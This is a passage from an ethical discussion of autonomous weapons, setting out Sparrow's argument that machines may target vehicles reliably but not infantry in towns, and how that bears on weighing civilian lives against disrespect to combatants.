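None of these accounts compares autonomous weapons with soldiers on similar missions. A fair comparison would have to account for where armies use each. Sparrow thinks machines may already be able to identify submarines, aircraft and tanks reliably as targets, perhaps more reliably than people can, but he doubts that they will be able to do the same with infantry in towns for the foreseeable future. A weapon used only against submarines would kill very few civilians because there would hardly ever be any near its targets. For the same reason it would save few civilians, so there would be little to weigh against any disrespect its use showed to the crews. Sparrow expects machines to do worst in places like the village in the example, where the machine spares three people.
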